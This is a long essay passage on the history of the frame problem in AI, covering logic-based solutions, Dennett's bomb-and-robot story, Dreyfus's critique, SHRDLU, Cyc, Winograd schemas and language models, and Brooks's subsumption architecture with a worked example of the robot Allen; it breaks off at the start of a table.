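McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They were trying to prove in logic that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will end up talking to the person at the other end. To complete the proof, they had to add a premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example with two rules:

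- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at place p.

Object A is red and in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Obviously there is now a blue object in the garden, but the two rules prove only that A is in the garden. Nothing in them rules out that moving an object changes its colour. To get the expected result, the designer has to add two "frame axioms":

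- If x has colour c before Move(x, p), it has colour c afterwards.
- If x is at place p before Paint(x, c), it is at place p afterwards.

Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms stating what each action does not change. For 50 actions and 200 properties, a robot would need nearly 10,000 of them.

STRIPS avoided the extra axioms by having the program leave every unlisted statement in place. Logicians wanted to express that assumption inside the logic, as a general law that a property stays the same unless there is evidence of a change. Classical logic cannot express such a law, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If A fell into a pot of green paint on its way to the garden, a reasoner should drop the conclusion that it is still blue. McCarthy and others therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information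 can cancel earlier conclusions. McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow.

In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a simple case in which it isn't enough to assume as few exceptions as possible to the rule that things stay the same. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at Fred, who is alive. If the gun stays loaded during the wait, Fred dies, and his death is an exception to the rule. If the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, that is also an exception, and Fred survives. Keeping exceptions to a minimum therefore doesn't rule out the second story in favor of the first.

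Raymond Reiter, a logician at Toronto, developed a solution that uses one axiom for each property, listing everything that can change it. The gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the action did not unload it. The axiom does not list waiting as a way to unload a gun, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. Likewise, A has a colour after an action if the action painted it that colour, or if it already had the colour and the action did not paint it another one. Moving is not listed as a way to change colour, so A is still blue in the garden. The number of axioms grows with N rather than M × N, but the designer has to know every way a property can change, and must rewrite the colour axiom on learning about the pot of paint.

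The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the narrow frame problem as "more-or-less solved". The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that whether most things stay the same depends on which properties one counts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on, so turning the refrigerator off changes a property of every particle in the universe. Reiter's method can represent this change with a single axiom, but it gives a designer no reason to include "blue" in the robot's vocabulary and exclude "fridgeon".

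### Dennett's robots and the broad problem

In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett (1984) used a story about three robots to present a much broader problem. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb with it.

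The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon would not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels would turn, when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, has a method for labelling each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

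R1 makes the kind of mistake that STRIPS could make. In Fikes and Nilsson's description of pushing, only the robot and the pushed object change place. If a small block had been on top of box 2, the model would have kept the block at its old location after the robot pushed the box. A designer can add a rule that things on top of a moving object move with it, but then needs another rule for things tied to the object and another for things leaning against it.

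R2D1's failure is more instructive because testing for relevance adds to the robot's work. Marvin Minsky had made the same point about logical systems, arguing that an axiom about relevance can't stop them from deriving unwanted theorems and adds "annoying statements about their irrelevancy." Dennett wanted a system that ignores most of what it knows without first examining it.

Dennett imagined R1D1 with perfect estimates of every probability, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon and a 0.999996 chance that there will be no live elephants in the room. The robot would still have to find the estimate about the bomb among all the others before the bomb exploded. Dennett therefore denied that the broad frame problem is just the old philosophical problem of how to justify expectations about the future.

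Fodor compared the frame problem to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. In his view, anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to a question, so it isn't safe to limit in advance what to consider. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone has to choose those terms first. Defenders of AI pointed out that people overlook obvious things, so a robot doesn't need a perfect method. Dennett agreed that people often do this, for example when they discover halfway up the stairs that a piano won't go round the corner. This lowers the standard a robot has to meet, but its designer still has to decide where it should stop looking.

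McCarthy wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow version, which he considered essentially solved. He liked McDermott's suggestion of "the prediction problem" for the rest. Separate names would have prevented much confusion, since philosophers and logicians argued for years about whether the frame problem was solved while meaning different things by it.

In the 1970s Minsky and Roger Schank had tried to control relevance with stereotypes. Minsky's "frames", which are unrelated to frame axioms, and Schank's "scripts" were data structures that held default assumptions about familiar situations, such as a child's birthday party. A system that recognised a party could assume there would be presents and a cake without reasoning about them. Dennett thought such systems did well as long as events followed the stereotype or a variation that the designer had foreseen. Otherwise, he thought,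 they repeated a fixed routine, as an insect might, until a designer patched them.

### Dreyfus's argument

Hubert Dreyfus thought that no amount of patching would help. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) never mentions the frame problem, but Dennett noticed that many of its complaints are close to it. Put together from several of his works, the argument has three premises:

1. Skilled people do not get their skill from rules, not even unconscious ones.
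2. A rule does not determine its own application. If a further rule is needed for that, the further rule has the same problem.
3. People escape this regress because they share a background of practices, which makes some things stand out as relevant. This background is not a set of facts.

If all three are true, a store of explicit facts and rules cannot produce common sense, however large it is.

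The Dreyfus brothers supported the first premise with examples of how people learn. A beginning driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver responds to the sound and feel of the car. They also tried an informal experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers, read out at about one a second, while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan still more than held his own. The adding presumably kept him from calculating moves deliberately, but the experiment does not rule out unconscious calculation, and one player is little evidence either way.

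Dennett argued that people must use information without being aware of it. He can make himself a midnight snack without thinking about it, but he would have acted differently if somebody had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the plate dirty. His behaviour is sensitive to a great deal of information, so he must be using that information somehow. Conscious reasoning was the only model anyone had of how this might work. The argument is good evidence that people use information unconsciously, but only weak evidence that they do so by reasoning with statements. Dennett half admitted this when he said that without this model "we are all utterly in the dark".

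Another reply is that the rules can belong to the theory of an agent without being inside the agent. A skilled driver might contain no rules, and a theorist could still explain the skill by stating what the driver in effect knows. As Kirsh explains, a designer can reason from explicit knowledge while building a machine and put only the results into its circuits. Stanley Rosenschein and his colleagues built systems this way. Nilsson accepted the method for some reactions but thought that real flexibility requires statements the machine can consult while it runs.

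Dreyfus and Dreyfus doubted that common sense always rests on knowledge that can be stated. Researchers who tried to write down everyday physics, such as how liquids pour, either needed more common sense to understand their own rules or arrived at formulas too complicated for any child, even though children handle water well. The brothers suggested that children learn typical responses to typical cases by playing with liquids and solids for years, and that there may be no theory of everyday physics to find.

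McCarthy's reply to the story of Achilles and the tortoise also applies in part to the second premise. A computer's circuits make it apply a rule without consulting another rule. So the second premise would be false if it meant that no machine could apply a rule.

Dreyfus's version of the regress is about recognising situations. A robot taking a cup from a cupboard should attend to the cup if it is making tea, and to the newly exposed shelf if it is cleaning. A programmer can write down what matters in each context, but the robot then has to recognise which context it is in. It recognises a context by certain features, and which features matter depends on a wider context. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts". A programmer can end the regress by giving the machine a fixed list of contexts and the signs of each. That works for chess and for Shakey's rooms, but neither side could prove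 whether a finite list would cover everyday life.

The third premise comes from Heidegger. Somebody using a hammer does not normally think of it as an object with a certain weight and shape. The hammer belongs with nails, boards, workshops and carpenters, and the user copes with all this through upbringing and practice. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that Heidegger's teacher, Edmund Husserl, had already given the obvious reply, that this background is simply a very large system of beliefs nobody has yet written down. Husserl spent some twenty-five years trying to spell out how people perceive everyday objects, found that he had to include more and more of the surrounding world, and at seventy-five called the work an "infinite task". The brothers saw Minsky's frames, with their fixed top level and default assumptions, as the same project in a new notation.

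In his history of the field, Newell acknowledged that AI researchers' replies to Dreyfus "have simply not engaged this issue". Many researchers reasoned that the problem must be solvable because people have solved it. Dreyfus could agree that people have solved it but deny that they did so by using facts.

The third premise has the weakest support. Husserl's difficulties and the failures of several programs show that the task is enormous, but not that it is impossible. Dennett added that everyone has this problem. Philosophers had long said that a child who has been spanked for taking cookies stops because the idea of cookies now leads to the idea of pain, but they never asked what mechanism gives ideas effects that suit their meanings. A philosopher who says that practices make relevant things stand out also needs to explain how they do so.

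Dreyfus took up that question in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). By then some AI researchers had tried to build on Heidegger, including Agre and Chapman with their game-playing program Pengi, but Dreyfus thought they had not gone far enough. He said Brooks's robots, too, responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and so avoided the frame problem without solving it. He preferred the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who described a brain as having a repertoire of "attractors", patterns its activity tends to settle into. Experience shapes the attractors, so an animal's past affects what it responds to. On Dreyfus's reading, the brain does this without storing a description of anything.

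Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, traces the disagreement to the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. Dreyfus blamed this assumption for part of the frame problem. Wheeler was more hopeful than Dreyfus about robots of Brooks's kind, but neither had a machine that could handle an open-ended range of situations. Dreyfus wrote that familiarity with the world lets people step back and figure out what is relevant, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, he did not explain how they do this.

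### Winograd changes his mind

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, was probably the most admired language program of its time. It conversed in typed English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and moved the objects with a simulated arm. A user could ask it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. SHRDLU identified what "it" referred to, moved other blocks out of the way if necessary, and could later explain why it had moved them.

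SHRDLU combined grammar with facts about the table and procedures for acting on it, so it used knowledge of its world to interpret sentences, as Bar-Hillel had said a translator must. But Winograd had decided in advance everything that could be true of that world. A block had a size, a shape, a colour and a position, but it could not be someone's property, a present or something to trip over. Researchers hoped to make such "microworlds" gradually more realistic and then join them together. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that the world of business or the theatre, unlike a self-contained table of blocks, makes sense only to people who already understand ordinary life, so joining microworlds together would achieve nothing.

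Winograd came to agree. He was one of the first to see the limits of the approach, after trying to extend it with frame-like structures, and by the 1980s he was teaching Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford. In 1986 he published *Understanding Computers and Cognition* with Fernando Flores, a former Chilean government minister. In one of its examples, a person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true and fits the dictionary meaning of "water", but it is absurd if the person is thirsty. It could be helpful if they want to know why the refrigerator is damp.

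A programmer could add a rule that "water" in a question about refrigerators means drinking water, but the rule would fail when someone wanted to know whether the refrigerator was damp. Winograd and Flores concluded that a word's meaning depends on the concerns of the people talking, and that a program can't take account of anything outside the list of objects and properties its designer fixed beforehand. They recommended building computers as tools to help people communicate, instead of trying to make computers understand.

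Winograd and Flores's book goes beyond Dreyfus, drawing also on the biologist Humberto Maturana and on the theory that speaking is a way of making commitments. Searle had contributed to that theory, but his Chinese room argument against AI was a separate objection. Winograd's change of mind carried weight because he had built SHRDLU and knew why it was hard to extend, though his judgement was about the methods he had tried.

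### Cyc

Douglas Lenat drew the opposite conclusion from the same failures. He thought that programs were brittle because they contained too little knowledge, and liked to describe a medical program that would diagnose measles in a rusty car because it lacked the information that cars do not catch diseases. Cyc, the project he began in 1984, was to contain "the millions of things that we all know", as Kirsh quotes him. Its vocabulary included ordinary terms such as "table" and "salt" along with technical ones such as "temporal projectability", which the team needed to state how long a fact can be expected to last.

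Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, made the case for the project in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), published in the same journal volume as Kirsh's essay. They argued that competence comes much more from specific knowledge than from clever reasoning methods. They also argued that an agent needs to know a lot about many subjects, because when it meets something unexpected it has to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject. They expected the early work to be slow, because people would have to enter the facts by hand. But they thought that once the system knew enough to understand ordinary text, it could learn the rest by reading, and later by making its own discoveries.

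Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, replied in the same volume with *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought they could work out which concepts people use and leave for later the question of how those concepts connect to the world. According to Kirsh, Smith's main worry was about separating these two tasks. If having the concept of salt depends on being able to taste it, pour it and notice when the soup has too much, then a system with only a list of statements about salt lacks most of what the concept requires. Smith also held that a statement's meaning and implications depend on the situation in which somebody uses it.

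After six years Cyc contained more than a million hand-entered assertions, according to *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*. Soon afterwards it left MCC, the Texas research consortium where it had begun, and Lenat continued it at his own company, Cycorp. Businesses and government agencies paid for applications, and Cyc eventually grew to tens of millions of assertions. Lenat worked on it until his death in 2023. He and Feigenbaum had predicted that Cyc would reach a stage where it could learn by reading on its own, but this never happened in the way they had predicted.

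Cyc's development also bears on the regress of contexts. The team found that it could not keep the whole collection consistent. For example, vampires do not exist, but in a conversation about novels, Dracula is a vampire. The team therefore divided the knowledge into "microtheories", each of which holds in some context. It also added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, because a general theorem prover was too slow on a collection of that size. These solutions were sensible and helped Cyc answer questions in areas its engineers had prepared. But somebody or something still had to choose the right microtheory, the step Dreyfus said would cause trouble.

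Cyc's results were poor for so large an effort, but they don't quite refute Lenat, who could always say that the collection was still too small. In *Why Did GOFAI become Gone AI?* (2025), a blogger who worked on knowledge representation in the 1980s agrees that size was decisive. He thinks explicit statements might be adequate in principle, but a lifetime of expert labour can record only a tiny part of what is needed. Dreyfus instead argued that statements were the wrong kind of thing to collect.

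### Winograd schemas and language models

In his work on SHRDLU, Winograd had used a pair of sentences to show how much understanding a pronoun can require. In one, the city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and "they" means the councillors. In the other, "feared" is replaced by "advocated", and "they" means the demonstrators. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made up of such pairs, which he named Winograd schemas. In another pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, or too small. As with Bar-Hillel's pen, the reader needs to know something about size and containers, because grammar doesn't settle the meaning.

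A program could not do well just by always choosing the subject of the sentence, because changing one word reverses the answer. Levesque and his colleagues also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve by counting which words often occur together. The best entry at a public contest in 2016 answered 58% of a set of similar pronoun questions correctly, not far above guessing.

Language models changed this within three years. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words, so it can estimate how probable a whole sentence is. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate, as in "the trophy is too big" and "the suitcase is too big", and chose the candidate that their models gave the higher probability. They got 64% right on a standard set of 273 questions. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained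 a stronger model on thousands of new questions of the same type, and it reached 90% on the standard set, close to human performance. GPT-3 came within a few points of that in 2020 without any special training.

Some of this success came from weaknesses in the test. The original questions were on the web, so they could have been in the models' training data, and some contained word associations that gave the answer away. Sakaguchi's group had written its larger set, WinoGrande, partly to remove such clues, and the same model scored only 79% on it. Later models closed most of that gap too, and today's can translate Bar-Hillel's sentence and explain the choice. Weaver was therefore right that a machine could use the surrounding words to work out a meaning, but those words are not enough by themselves, as Bar-Hillel argued, and the model also uses what it has learned from billions of other sentences.

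In their essay for Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), the Dreyfus brothers warned that the problem of common sense might return for neural networks. A network has to treat new cases as similar to old ones, and there are always many ways of being similar. To generalise as people do, they thought, it might need human needs and emotions and a humanlike body that can be injured. Language models learned to judge what is relevant in a sentence with none of these, which counts against part of what Dreyfus believed. A follower of Dreyfus could reply that the models got this judgement from text written by people with bodies and needs. That may be true, but it would still mean that a system can acquire much of the human sense of relevance second-hand, which the brothers did not expect.

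The models also support Dreyfus on the point he cared about most. Nobody gave them a rule about trophies and suitcases or a list of contexts, and nobody had to find the basic elements of everyday life first. The brothers had foreseen this possibility too. They discussed Geoffrey Hinton's small network that learned family relationships. A few of its units corresponded roughly to features that people use, such as generation, but most had no meaning anyone could name. The brothers took this as a sign that a system could act intelligently in a domain without having a theory of it. A defender of representation can reply that a model that answers the suitcase question correctly must contain something that stands for size, even if no programmer put it there. If so, Dreyfus was right about explicit rules but may have been wrong about representation.

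Winograd schemas test only part of the broad frame problem, because the sentence already names the two things to choose between, whereas R1D1's designers had not told it to think about the bomb. Language models absorbed far more knowledge than Lenat's team could type in, and they stored it in a different form, so their success doesn't settle whether Cyc failed because it was too small or because it consisted of statements. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to build a collection of explicit statements as large as what a language model has learned and test whether a program could find the relevant statements in it.

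## Brooks's case against internal models

Rodney Brooks wrote "Intelligence without representation" in 1986 and 1987, soon after Lenat began work on Cyc, but the paper did not appear in a journal until 1991. Lenat wanted to give programs far more knowledge, whereas Brooks argued that a robot could cope with a busy room better if it kept no description of the room to reason about. Dreyfus had reached a related view through Heidegger, but Brooks said his own work rested purely on engineering considerations.

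Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes an interview in which Brooks recalled how his doubts began. Roboticists used very complex mathematics for movement, and it seemed to him that animals could not be doing that, since an insect can fly around and navigate "with just a hundred thousand neurons".

### The argument

Brooks began the paper by arguing that human-level intelligence was "too complex and little understood" for researchers to divide correctly into parts. They had still divided it into areas such as vision, planning, learning and knowledge representation, trusting that the parts would one day fit together. He compared them to inventors in the 1890s who want to build a flying machine, spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747, and then go home and start copying the seats and double-glazed windows.

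Brooks proposed building a complete robot at every stage. The first would be very simple, but it would have real sensors and motors and run in ordinary surroundings. Builders would add another ability only after that robot worked. Each stage would thus test whether the parts worked together.

Building several robots like this led Brooks to conclude that for very simple intelligence "explicit representations and models of the world simply get in the way", and that it is better to use the world as its own model. He also hypothesized, more boldly, that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building the bulkiest parts of any intelligent system.

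Brooks argued that internal models are slow to build and go out of date. By his account, Shakey and the other early robots spent much of their computing time on perception and building the model, and relatively little on planning and acting. If somebody moved a box after Shakey had recorded its position, the model was wrong until Shakey checked again with its camera. A robot that reads its sensors every second and acts directly on the readings has no old record to correct. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) summarized the argument in a slogan, "the world is its own best model", and added that the trick is to sense the world appropriately and often enough. This works only for things within range of the sensors, a limit that Kirsh stressed in his reply.

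The robots of 1987 mostly avoided obstacles and explored rooms, so they provided much less support than the hypothesis needs. Brooks also argued from evolution, which took far longer to produce perception and movement than to get from there to language and reasoning. Some colleagues suspected he was exaggerating on purpose and that he knew robots would need a mixture of old and new methods. Brooks denied this. He thought the new approach could "cover the whole story", including human intelligence, and considered it an empirical question whether he was right.

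### Who does the abstraction

Brooks accused AI researchers of doing the hardest part of the work themselves. In one stock problem, a hungry person is sitting on a chair and can see a banana hanging from the ceiling, just out of reach. A planning program does not get a picture of this scene. It gets symbols such as PERSON, CHAIR and BANANAS, along with statements like these two from the paper:

- (CAN (SIT-ON PERSON CHAIR))
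- (CAN (STAND-ON PERSON CHAIR))

The program then searches for a sequence of actions that ends with the person holding the banana, much as STRIPS searched for a way to bring three boxes together.

Both statements are true, but somebody has already decided that the chair matters and that its colour does not. Real chairs vary in shape, size and material, and no vision program of the time could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary pictures. A young child who sees a photograph of the scene can suggest what to do. Brooks thought that picking out the few facts that matter from the photograph was the essence of intelligence, and that researchers did this themselves, "leaving little for the AI programs to do but search". Which facts matter also depends on the task. Brooks pointed out that a program deciding whether the bananas are rotten may need quite a different description of them.

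The paper's other example is MYCIN, the program that advised on blood infections. If a doctor told it that a patient with a ruptured aorta was losing a pint of blood a minute, MYCIN would try to find a bacterial cause. It had rules about infections but no model of what a human body is or what can plausibly happen to one. Doctors made up for this by consulting it only about patients who might have an infection. Lenat's story of the rusty car diagnosed with measles illustrates the same problem.

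Brooks expected the reply that simplifying a problem is normal in science, and that vision researchers would supply the descriptions later. He doubted this for two reasons. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had observed that each species perceives its own world, or *Merkwelt*, so categories that suit people might not suit a robot with sonars. Researchers also took their categories from introspection, which is a poor guide to what goes on in the brain. Most people, for example, never notice the large blind spot in each eye.

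Brooks's complaint that researchers did the abstraction for their programs fits some programs better than others. Shakey did turn camera pictures into statements about boxes, although SRI had painted the boxes in plain colours and chosen the predicates beforehand. The complaint also doesn't count against representation itself, because a program that did its own abstraction might still produce symbols and reason with them. Given a photograph of a hungry person, a chair and a hanging banana, today's AI models that accept images can suggest standing on the chair. Their developers trained them on enormous numbers of pictures and sentences instead of writing the categories by hand. Brooks was right that the programs of 1987 lacked most of this ability, but machines have since acquired it without first learning to move around a room.

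### Decomposition by function and by activity

Brooks attributed the problem to the sense-model-plan-act framework that Shakey followed. He criticised this decomposition by function in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) describes this kind of division as the dominant view in the mid-1980s.

No part of such a chain can move the robot by itself, so the builders need a version of every part before they can run the robot. A change to one part may force changes to its neighbours. The parts also need a common notation in which the vision program can pass its results to the planner. Brooks thought the real reason representation had become so important to the field was that it provided "an interface between otherwise isolated modules and conference papers".

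In decomposition by activity, each part produces one kind of behaviour and has its own path from the sensors to the motors. The first part is therefore already a working robot, and engineers add the others one at a time. The 1986 paper lists eight levels of competence:

- Level 0: avoid contact with objects, whether they are moving or still.
- Level 1: wander about without hitting things.
- Level 2: explore by heading for distant places that look reachable.
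- Level 3: build a map and plan routes from place to place.
- Level 4: notice changes in the fixed surroundings.
- Level 5: reason about identifiable objects and perform tasks with them.
- Level 6: make and carry out plans that change the world.
- Level 7: reason about how objects behave, and modify plans accordingly.

By then Brooks had built levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2. The upper levels, with their maps, objects and plans, closely resemble Shakey. In the paper, Brooks even calls map making "of crucial importance" and says that a robot must model the world in three dimensions. So the rejection of representation was not part of the original layered design. Brooks added it in another paper, which he started writing the same year.

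Brooks's layered design has practical advantages that do not depend on his case against internal models. If a robot starts misbehaving after engineers add a layer, they know to look for the fault in that layer. The robot can also pursue several goals at once. In Brooks's example, a robot inspecting railway sleepers hears a train. Getting off the track becomes far more important than finishing the inspection, but the robot must still keep its balance. Because all the layers run at the same time, the designer doesn't need a central program to decide that balance still matters.

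### The subsumption architecture

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture because a higher layer can take over, or subsume, the role of a lower one. Each layer consists of small modules, and each module is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a few states and changes state by fixed rules. None of the modules Brooks had written needed as many as sixteen states. In each state, a module sends a message, changes one of its stored values, tests a condition to choose between two next states, or waits for a message or the end of a timed delay.

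The module called Avoid, for example, has one input for the combined push from nearby obstacles and another for the direction in which the robot should go. It cycles through four states:

- NIL: wait until a force and a heading have both arrived.
- PLAN: add them together and store the result.
- GO: return to NIL if the result would move the robot for less than a second; otherwise continue.
- START: turn the result into a motor command, send it and return to NIL.

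The modules communicate only by sending short messages along fixed wires. On later robots, a message was usually an 8- or 16-bit number, and sometimes a single bit. The modules share no memory, so one cannot look up what another has found. Each input holds only the latest message, which replaces the previous one even if the receiver has not read it, and the sender gets no acknowledgement. Brooks considered it normal for a module to send ten messages for every one the receiver examined. Losing messages does little harm when they report the current distance to a wall, because a newer measurement will soon follow, but it would ruin a logical proof, in which every step depends on earlier ones.

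A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways:

- Suppression acts on a module's input. A message on the suppressing wire blocks the usual input for a set time and takes its place.
- Inhibition acts on a module's output. A message on the inhibiting wire blocks the output for a set time and puts nothing in its place.

A connection's time constant is how long one message suppresses or inhibits a wire. In the 1986 program, a command from Avoid suppressed the usual input of Turn, the module that steers the robot, with a time constant of 20. Brooks later preferred much shorter periods. In most of his robots at that time, the clock ticked every 0.04 seconds and a message suppressed or inhibited a wire for two ticks, so a higher module had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped, the lower layer regained control in less than a tenth of a second.

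The lower layers run continuously and the designer never has to alter them, but the layers are not fully independent. The avoid module in the second layer gets its force from a module in the first, so the designer of the second layer has to know how the first one works inside.

The philosopher Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, cites a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that names three drawbacks of robots like Brooks's. They fail when they have to combine sensor data over time in complicated ways, they are hard to adapt to a different task, and their programs become hard to understand when many simple machines interact. Brooks was cheerful about the last drawback. Jordanous quotes him as writing that there were no plans for his research robots, which were "patch upon patch upon kludge".

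### Allen

Allen, the first robot with this architecture, was about 17 inches across and 30 inches tall. It had two cameras and a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by timing echoes. A Lisp machine elsewhere in the laboratory simulated the modules and their wires and controlled the robot by radio. Brooks ran Allen in a cluttered laboratory and a machine room and, as a matter of principle, built no special environment for it.

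Allen's first layer keeps it away from obstacles. Every second, the Sonar module turns the twelve readings into a small map that gives the direction and distance of whatever is around the robot. The Collide module checks this map for anything straight ahead, and if there is something, it sends a signal that halts the robot. Meanwhile the Feelforce module treats every obstacle as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that decreases with the square of the distance. If obstacle *i* is at distance *d*ᵢ in the direction of the unit vector **u**ᵢ, the total force is

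**F** = −Σ **u**ᵢ / *d*ᵢ²

An obstacle half a metre away therefore pushes four times as hard as one a metre away. If the total force is above a threshold, the Runaway module sends it to the Turn module, which points the robot in the direction of the force, and the Forward module drives the robot that way. With only this layer, Allen sat in an open space until somebody approached, and then moved off. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

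The second layer makes the robot wander. A module called Wander picks a random heading about every ten seconds. The Avoid module treats this heading as a pull, adds it to the push from the obstacles and sends the result to Turn, where it suppresses the command from Runaway. Collide's signal still halts the robot if something is straight ahead.

The third layer sends the robot to distant places. When Allen has been idle for a few seconds, the Whenlook module inhibits wandering and starts a search for a stretch of free space. Brooks meant to use the cameras for this search, but their software was not finished, so he used the sonars. The Pathplan module stores the chosen destination as an angle and a distance, and sends the Avoid module headings that replace the random ones. The Integrate module adds up the robot's movements, measured at the wheels, so that Pathplan can correct for detours.

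Allen did not hit any moving or stationary obstacles in several hours of running, though Brooks admitted that the moving ones had "been careful to move slowly". Allen's lowest layer handled moving obstacles, a problem that Shakey's team had postponed. But Shakey could push a particular box to a particular place, while Allen had no task beyond getting around.

### A person steps into the path

Suppose Allen is heading for a spot six metres straight ahead, with a wall two metres to its left. A person steps in front of it and stops a metre away. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, but the steps follow Brooks's description.

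Collide finds something straight ahead in the sonar map and sends its signal. Forward stops the robot and resets Turn, which can now accept a new command. The person is wide enough to reflect two sonar beams, one straight ahead and the next 30 degrees to the left. The wall returns an echo only to the sonar that faces it squarely, because the other beams glance off. Feelforce adds up the pushes from these three echoes. Pathplan still sends the heading for the distant spot, which counts as a forward pull with a strength of 3, and Avoid adds this pull to the pushes.

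| Source | Distance | Strength | Forward | To the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, straight ahead | 1 m | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Person, 30° to the left | 1 m | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Wall, 90° to the left | 2 m | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pull of the destination | | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.36 | 1.13 | 0.75 |

The total points about 34 degrees to the right and, if the threshold is 1, is strong enough to act on, so Allen turns and starts to go round the person. The first layer alone would have made Allen retreat, because without the pull of the destination, the pushes add up to a force of about 2 that points mostly backwards. Runaway still sends Turn a command to retreat, but Turn does not receive it while Avoid is suppressing it. If a fault stopped Avoid from sending messages, Allen would back away from the person, which is also reasonable.

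If Allen rolls 1.5 metres in the new direction, it ends up 1.25 metres forward and 0.83 metres to the right of its original line. Integrate sends these figures to Pathplan, which calculates that the destination is now another 4.75 metres forward and 0.83 metres to the left. If the person has walked on, Allen next heads about 10 degrees to the left of its original direction. It will not arrive at exactly the right spot, because wheels slip and the program cannot detect this.

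No module in Allen ever records that a person is in the room. Once the person leaves, the echo is missing from the next sonar reading and the push stops. Shakey would have given the obstacle a name and a position, and would then have had to keep that entry up to date. But Shakey could also have used the entry later, for instance to plan a route around the blocked spot, whereas Allen has no stored entry to use.

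The same arithmetic can leave Allen stuck. If a sonar error puts the destination behind a wall, the push from the wall grows as the robot approaches, while the pull stays the same. With a pull of 3 and an echo only from straight ahead, the push reaches 2 at about 0.7 metres from the wall. If the robot gets any closer, the total falls below the threshold, so Avoid sends no command and the robot stands still. After a few seconds, Whenlook starts a new search and Allen sets off for somewhere else. Allen keeps no record of what went wrong, so it could choose a place behind the same wall again.

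### What Brooks denied

Allen's modules contain a map of nearby obstacles, a destination and an estimate of how far the robot has travelled. Each seems to represent something and can be wrong, as when the destination is behind a wall. One can therefore ask in what sense Allen was intelligent "without representation".

In a section of the 1987 paper titled "No representation versus no central representation", Brooks first denied that his robots have a central representation, meaning a single model that the whole system consults. Each layer takes what it needs from the sensors, and only an observer sees one agent with one purpose. He then made the stronger claim that even inside a layer there are no representations of the traditional kind. The most one could say was that "one number is passed from a process to another", and one can interpret that number only by looking at the state of both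 processes.

Brooks knew that somebody might call these numbers implicit representations, but he rejected the term because they differ from standard representations in too many ways. They contain no variables to fill in, and the robot has no rules to select by matching patterns and no choices to make. STRIPS had all three, whereas Feelforce only adds up forces.

These differences are real, but they show only that Allen does not reason with its representations, not that it has none. A printed street map has no variables or rules either, and it still represents the streets. If the argument about needing both processes disqualifies Allen's numbers, it also disqualifies Shakey's statements, because the string AT(BOX1, b) means nothing apart from the programs that write and use it.

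Brooks did not keep to his refusal of internal representation. Describing the robot Allen in 1990, he wrote that "the internal representation used" was that every sonar return represented a repulsive force. In the 1986 paper, he wrote that Pathplan "takes a goal specification" consisting of an angle and a distance, though he later said that he rejected explicit representations of goals within the machine. He could answer that no central process chooses this goal from a list, but the robot still stores the goal and compares it with its actual movements.

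In "Intelligence without Reason" (1991), Brooks complained that critics had accused him of allowing no representation of the world at all, a criticism he called "invalid". He said that he had rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI, but that a robot could have representations that are partial models of the world. He pointed to a passage in the earlier paper about layers that extract only the aspects of the world relevant to them. By then he had a robot, Toto, that used the same kind of simple machines to build a map of landmarks. He summed up the earlier paper as saying that intelligent behaviour does not require "explicit manipulable internal representations".

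STRIPS's model was manipulable, meaning the program could apply an imagined action to it, check the result and try another action. To do this, a program has to create new structures, copy them and link them together. Brooks considered such structures very hard to build in a subsumption program because its network of machines is fixed. Any search also has to stay small because the program cannot create new branches as it runs.

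That leaves three claims of different strength:

| Claim | What it excludes | Does Allen fit? |
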